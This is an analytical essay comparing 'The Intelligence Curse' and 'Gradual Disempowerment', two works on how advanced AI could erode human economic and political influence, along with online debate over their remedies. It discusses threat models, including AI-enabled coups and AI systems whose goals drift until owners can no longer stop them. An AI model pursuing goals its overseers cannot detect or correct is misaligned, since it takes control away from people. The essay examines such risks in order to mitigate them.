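Drago and Laine mostly expect people to remain at the top. They describe the powerful actors in an automated economy as "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)". In their worst case, humanity goes extinct, perhaps because money and power favour AI over human prosperity for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think that the owners could lose control along with everyone else. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the English landowners, who started with the wealth but fell behind industrial entrepreneurs. By analogy, people who own a great deal when AI arrives may fall behind the AI systems that run the new economy.

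The comparison with landowners is a good reply to the idea that early wealth guarantees lasting power. But industrial entrepreneurs could keep what they earned, while under today's law, an AI system's earnings belong to its owner. Owners could also afford AI systems to monitor their other AI systems, and could call on courts and police to enforce their property rights.

Even so, those rights might stop giving owners real control, and pyramid replacement makes this more likely. A board that has dismissed its executives because AI makes better decisions will find it hard to know when to overrule the AI. Shareholders would still receive dividends, but they might have little idea what the company was doing or why. How much this matters depends largely on alignment. If the AI reliably pursued the owners' goals, the owners would remain powerful without understanding the details, much as the owner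 of an airline need not know how to fly. If the AI's goals drifted, the owners might not notice until they could no longer stop it.

Owners who expect to keep control stand to gain from other people's loss of bargaining power, so they have less reason to prevent it. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right that owners could lose control too, even the richest have a selfish reason to be careful.

Laine describes a coup carried out with AI as the most sudden form the intelligence curse could take. Coups have needed many soldiers to take part or stand aside, but far fewer people would have to cooperate if machines did the fighting. However, a government could program its weapons to accept orders only from authorised people, and software may be harder to subvert than a chain of command that relies on custom. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier overall.

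A coup using AI could happen before AI can do most people's jobs, because the plotters would mainly need it to replace soldiers and police. They would still depend on everyone else's work when they took power, so people could go on strike, but the new rulers' AI forces would not refuse to break the strike.

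## The remedies each proposes and the debate over them

Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and his co-authors, want people to use their bargaining power while they can still strike, vote and refuse orders, but the two groups disagree about what people should ask for.

### Measurement, limits and an open question

Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest four lines of work, beginning with measuring how much influence people still have. Statisticians could track the labour share, how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular writing and music comes from AI. Statisticians could also track how complicated new laws are, since citizens can't easily defend their interests under laws they don't understand.

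Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring people to oversee critical decisions, restricting AI systems from owning assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and subsidise their work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Each limit reduces what AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the more companies gain by lobbying against the limit or getting round it. Limits work better when countries adopt them together. If one country requires a human underwriter to approve every loan and its neighbours don't, borrowers will go abroad for a faster answer.

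To strengthen people's influence, "Gradual Disempowerment" recommends faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and rules to keep AI's work in law and science understandable. It also recommends AI representatives, each loyal to one person, to advise that person and act for them.

The remaining proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human ends. Kulveit and colleagues include this open question among their remedies because nobody has yet convincingly described how people could keep real influence in a society full of very capable AI. Without such a description, it is hard to know what the other measures should aim for.

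### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine do offer a plan, which they sum up as avert, diffuse and democratise.

The first part is to build defences against pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Drago and Laine want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Besides preventing disasters, they want to deny governments an excuse to take control of AI, because they doubt that any government would give up that control.

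"The Intelligence Curse" opposes both pauses and national AI projects because they would concentrate power. It criticises the campaign group PauseAI for proposing a global body that could decide who may train all but the smallest AI models, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for proposing a locked-down government project. It compares such plans to the Soviet Union, where Marxists expected the state to wither away but Stalin used its power to repress people.

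This comparison is a stronger argument against a monopoly on AI than against a ban. A government with the sole right to build AGI would control the main source of income and could enforce its will with machines. Under a ban, nobody would get that power, and people's work would stay valuable. Inspectors would still need intrusive powers to enforce a worldwide ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles without merging their governments. Drago and Laine themselves suggest that AI auditors could help verify arms-control treaties.

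"The Intelligence Curse" uses "diffuse" to mean spreading AI widely, at first in forms that make people more productive instead of replacing them. It calls for better tools for directing AI and easy ways for a small business to train a model on its own knowledge. It also calls for lower prices, because a system that costs $20,000 a year may be a bargain for a company that wants to replace an employee but is too expensive for the employee to buy.

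"The Intelligence Curse" draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. A builder knows which supplier delivers late, and a nurse knows which patients play down their pain. If AI needs such knowledge, the people who have it keep some bargaining power, provided they don't give it away.

Drago and Laine accept that this won't last forever. For the longer term they propose alignment to the user, which means training an AI to serve one person's goals and judgement in detail, rather than a general or corporate standard. Each person's AI would earn money for them, and the state would tax it as the person's income. The state would then have a financial reason to look after its citizens, but only as long as the AI's earnings depended on them. For example, the state gains by keeping a translator healthy and educated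 if her ear for dialogue makes her AI earn more. But if the AI would earn just as much without her, her income depends only on her legal right to its earnings, which the state could abolish without losing any output.

Governments would democratise by reforming campaign finance, fighting corruption and speeding up courts and legislatures. AI could give politicians a detailed understanding of what voters think and show voters which companies had lobbied for a bill.

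Many of the proposals in "The Intelligence Curse" also appear in Gradual Disempowerment, including AI systems that represent people's interests, faster democratic processes, limits on what AI systems can own and ways to share the wealth. Drago and Laine would bar AI systems from owning any assets and from sitting on company boards. They also suggest a public fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens a share of the returns, although such payments could leave people dependent on the state.

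Drago and Laine expect institutions to weaken once powerful actors stop needing people, so they put incentives first. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on international coordination and research. In practice, each approach needs some of the other. A law against AI shareholders is an institution, and it would come under the most pressure when AI became better at investing than people. Governments would also need an incentive to sign an international agreement.

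### What to work on first

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, assigns the two works together in its AGI strategy course. People on LessWrong also debated the two sets of remedies together in spring 2025, and mostly disagreed about priorities.

By the end of May, Douglas had published a list of research projects. He wanted someone to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers. Putting AI development into a single national laboratory, for example, might reduce reckless racing but make a coup easier. Other projects would examine whether property rights would survive, look for historical parallels, or simulate societies of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them. He expected red tape to fail in the long term but thought it crucial in the short term, so he wanted people to find barriers that were both useful and workable. He thought a motivated undergraduate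 could make progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He considered aligning a whole civilisation much harder, and his best guess was that people would have to wait for early, aligned AGI systems to solve it.

Greenblatt disagreed with some of this list in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, which he wrote in about an hour and a half. He worries more about misaligned AI, but he recommended three measures to anyone concerned about these two risks.

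The most original proposal is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, with enough access to change the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Inspectors would check that the access was adequate, or the companies would give their weights to secure third parties that could provide it. Outside firms could then compete to offer the model most loyal to its user, as several companies build rival web browsers on Google's Chromium code. A separate safeguard would block uses such as making bioweapons. Greenblatt thinks AI companies could make roughly as much profit as before, so they would have less reason to resist interoperability than a demand to give their models away.

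This also limits how much the proposal could achieve. A commenter objected that AI companies get their power from profits and from having better models than the public, and that letting outsiders retrain their models removes neither. A reply suggested that outside firms might capture some of the profits, but then the AI companies would have more reason to resist. Interoperability would therefore do more to make models loyal to their users than to spread wealth. A saver, for example, could at least get advice from a model that put the saver's interests before the AI company's.

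Greenblatt also wants everyone to have an AI representative. It could invest a person's savings as well as other investors do, and warn people if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He believes this would mostly solve the problem if people got capable, loyal representatives early enough. Drago asked whether this differed from aligning an AI to its user, and Greenblatt said it did not.

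His third measure is to raise public awareness through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and frequent releases of new models. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between people's representatives and the AI that companies use internally.

Greenblatt would put less effort into most of the other proposals. He thinks open-source AI would struggle to compete with the big companies' models, and that forcing companies to release very capable models would be dangerous. Redistribution and defending democracy seem good to him, but he thinks working on them now would probably achieve less for the effort. He would have AI representatives do much of the research on aligning a civilisation. Laine replied that AI that is good at raising its scores on technical tests might not do genuine work on such vague questions. He also asked what Greenblatt made of Hayek's argument, since Greenblatt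 doubted that local data mattered much. Greenblatt, who had said he did not plan to engage with the comments, did not answer.

### Would a citizen's AI be outmatched?

One commenter asked whether states and companies would have representatives too. If a citizen had only GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model, the commenter expected the government to talk the citizen's AI into whatever it wanted.

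Kulveit (2025) developed this objection a few days later in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for much more computing power. Its AI systems can also share information and follow a single plan, while citizens' representatives pursue millions of different aims. Kulveit still wants people to have AI representatives, but thinks they also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

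How badly a citizen would be outmatched depends on the task. In an appeal against a tax bill, extra computing power may add nothing once the citizen's AI has found the relevant rule. In share trading, a slightly better model could take most of the profit. Drago and Laine consider in a footnote whether greater intelligence brings increasing or diminishing returns, and know of no general answer. Kulveit and his colleagues at ACS tried to study the question by having AI systems bargain with one another, but lack of funding forced them to cut the experiments almost to nothing.

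A reader of Kulveit's post suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs could debate in a giant parliament. This would remove the inequality but put the government in charge of the systems meant to protect people from it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post had already warned that a government could insist that every representative obey the law first, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that powerful people and organisations have conflicting interests, so some of them might defend the system.

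The commenter who worried about rewritten laws also thought that AI representatives would arrive too late. The commenter argued that while AI is weak, skilled lawyers and officials will get more out of it than ordinary people, and that by the time it is good enough that the user's skill no longer matters, it will also have taken the user's job. This is too pessimistic, because AI could help someone challenge an insurer long before it could do every job, and people would not lose their votes as soon as they lost their wages. But the argument explains why Greenblatt wants representatives to arrive early.

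A representative might also serve the wrong wishes. Kulveit objects that economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. If an AI companion has persuaded a lonely man that he needs no one else, a faithful representative may help him avoid his friends. Greenblatt wants representatives to tell people when they might change their minds on reflection, but he would let people turn this advice off.

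Laine called AI representatives "a big part of the future I'm excited to build towards". On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Drago discussed his company Workshop Labs' efforts to protect users' privacy. Privacy matters because an AI aligned to one person needs to know that person very well, and anyone else who obtained that knowledge could use it to manipulate or replace them.

### How much time could better tools buy?

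In April 2025, Drago and Laine believed that people had at least a few years before AI overtook them at vague tasks that require a lot of context. They cited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. If the trend at the time continued, AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time.

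Faster progress would shorten this drastically. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could already complete 27-hour tasks half the time, and that this length doubled every 3.6 months. A month of work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed would be

log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6,

which would take nine to ten months. The seven-year estimate was for 80% reliability, which is a harder standard. If AI could reach 80% only on tasks a fifth as long, that would add 2.3 doublings, or about eight months, making roughly a year and a half in all. Counting all 720 hours of a calendar month would add about another eight months.

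Drago and Laine cited measurements of AI's performance on clearly defined software tasks. They expected AI to take longer to learn vaguer work, because training data for it is hard to collect and the results are hard to score automatically. Companies also take time to reorganise around new technology. People may therefore remain useful well after AI can do programming tasks that take a person a month.

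Douglas thinks it is valuable to prolong the period when a person working with AI can do more than AI alone, but better tools might not extend it by much. Greenblatt replies that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, and that the most effective way to make AI more helpful is probably to make it more capable in general, which also helps it replace people. Laine believes developers have more choice than this suggests, because the race to build autonomous AI agents is driven about as much by the industry's beliefs and culture as by what is technically obvious. He adds that even a short period could matter if AI let people achieve a great deal in their last year of useful work.

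Most people couldn't save enough in a short period to become significant owners. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and saves a tenth of it for two extra years ends up with $10,000 plus interest, which would buy a tiny stake in an automated economy. The two years would be more useful politically, because they would include a US congressional election and unions could negotiate while strikes still hurt. Drago and Laine also want to use the time to build political movements, but that makes their plan depend heavily on the institutions they expect to weaken.

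### Bans, and the case for waiting

A ban on some kinds of AI could buy more time than any tool. One commenter on Greenblatt's post was surprised that neither the post nor the two original works gave much consideration to a ban like the one proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Another commenter replied that states could use force to uphold a ban, but it was hard to see why they would agree to one, since each would like its rivals to stop while it carried on. The second commenter guessed that AI would have to help people coordinate, and so wanted developers to work on that ability first. Leaders would also find it easier to agree if they believed they could lose control of AI themselves.

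*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an argument for postponing work on the problem. AI takeovers and coups are urgent dangers because it may be too late to respond by the time people notice them. A gradual loss of influence would be easier to understand once it had begun, and powerful AI could help people respond. If everyone were losing out, everyone would also have a strong incentive to fix the problem.

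This is a good reason to postpone some of the research, especially the kind Douglas expects AI to do better, but not to postpone bargaining, because strikes give workers no leverage once nobody needs their work. Some laws are also easier to pass early. Drago and Laine want to bar AI systems from company boards now, while the idea of an AI board member still sounds silly and no company would lose much from a ban.
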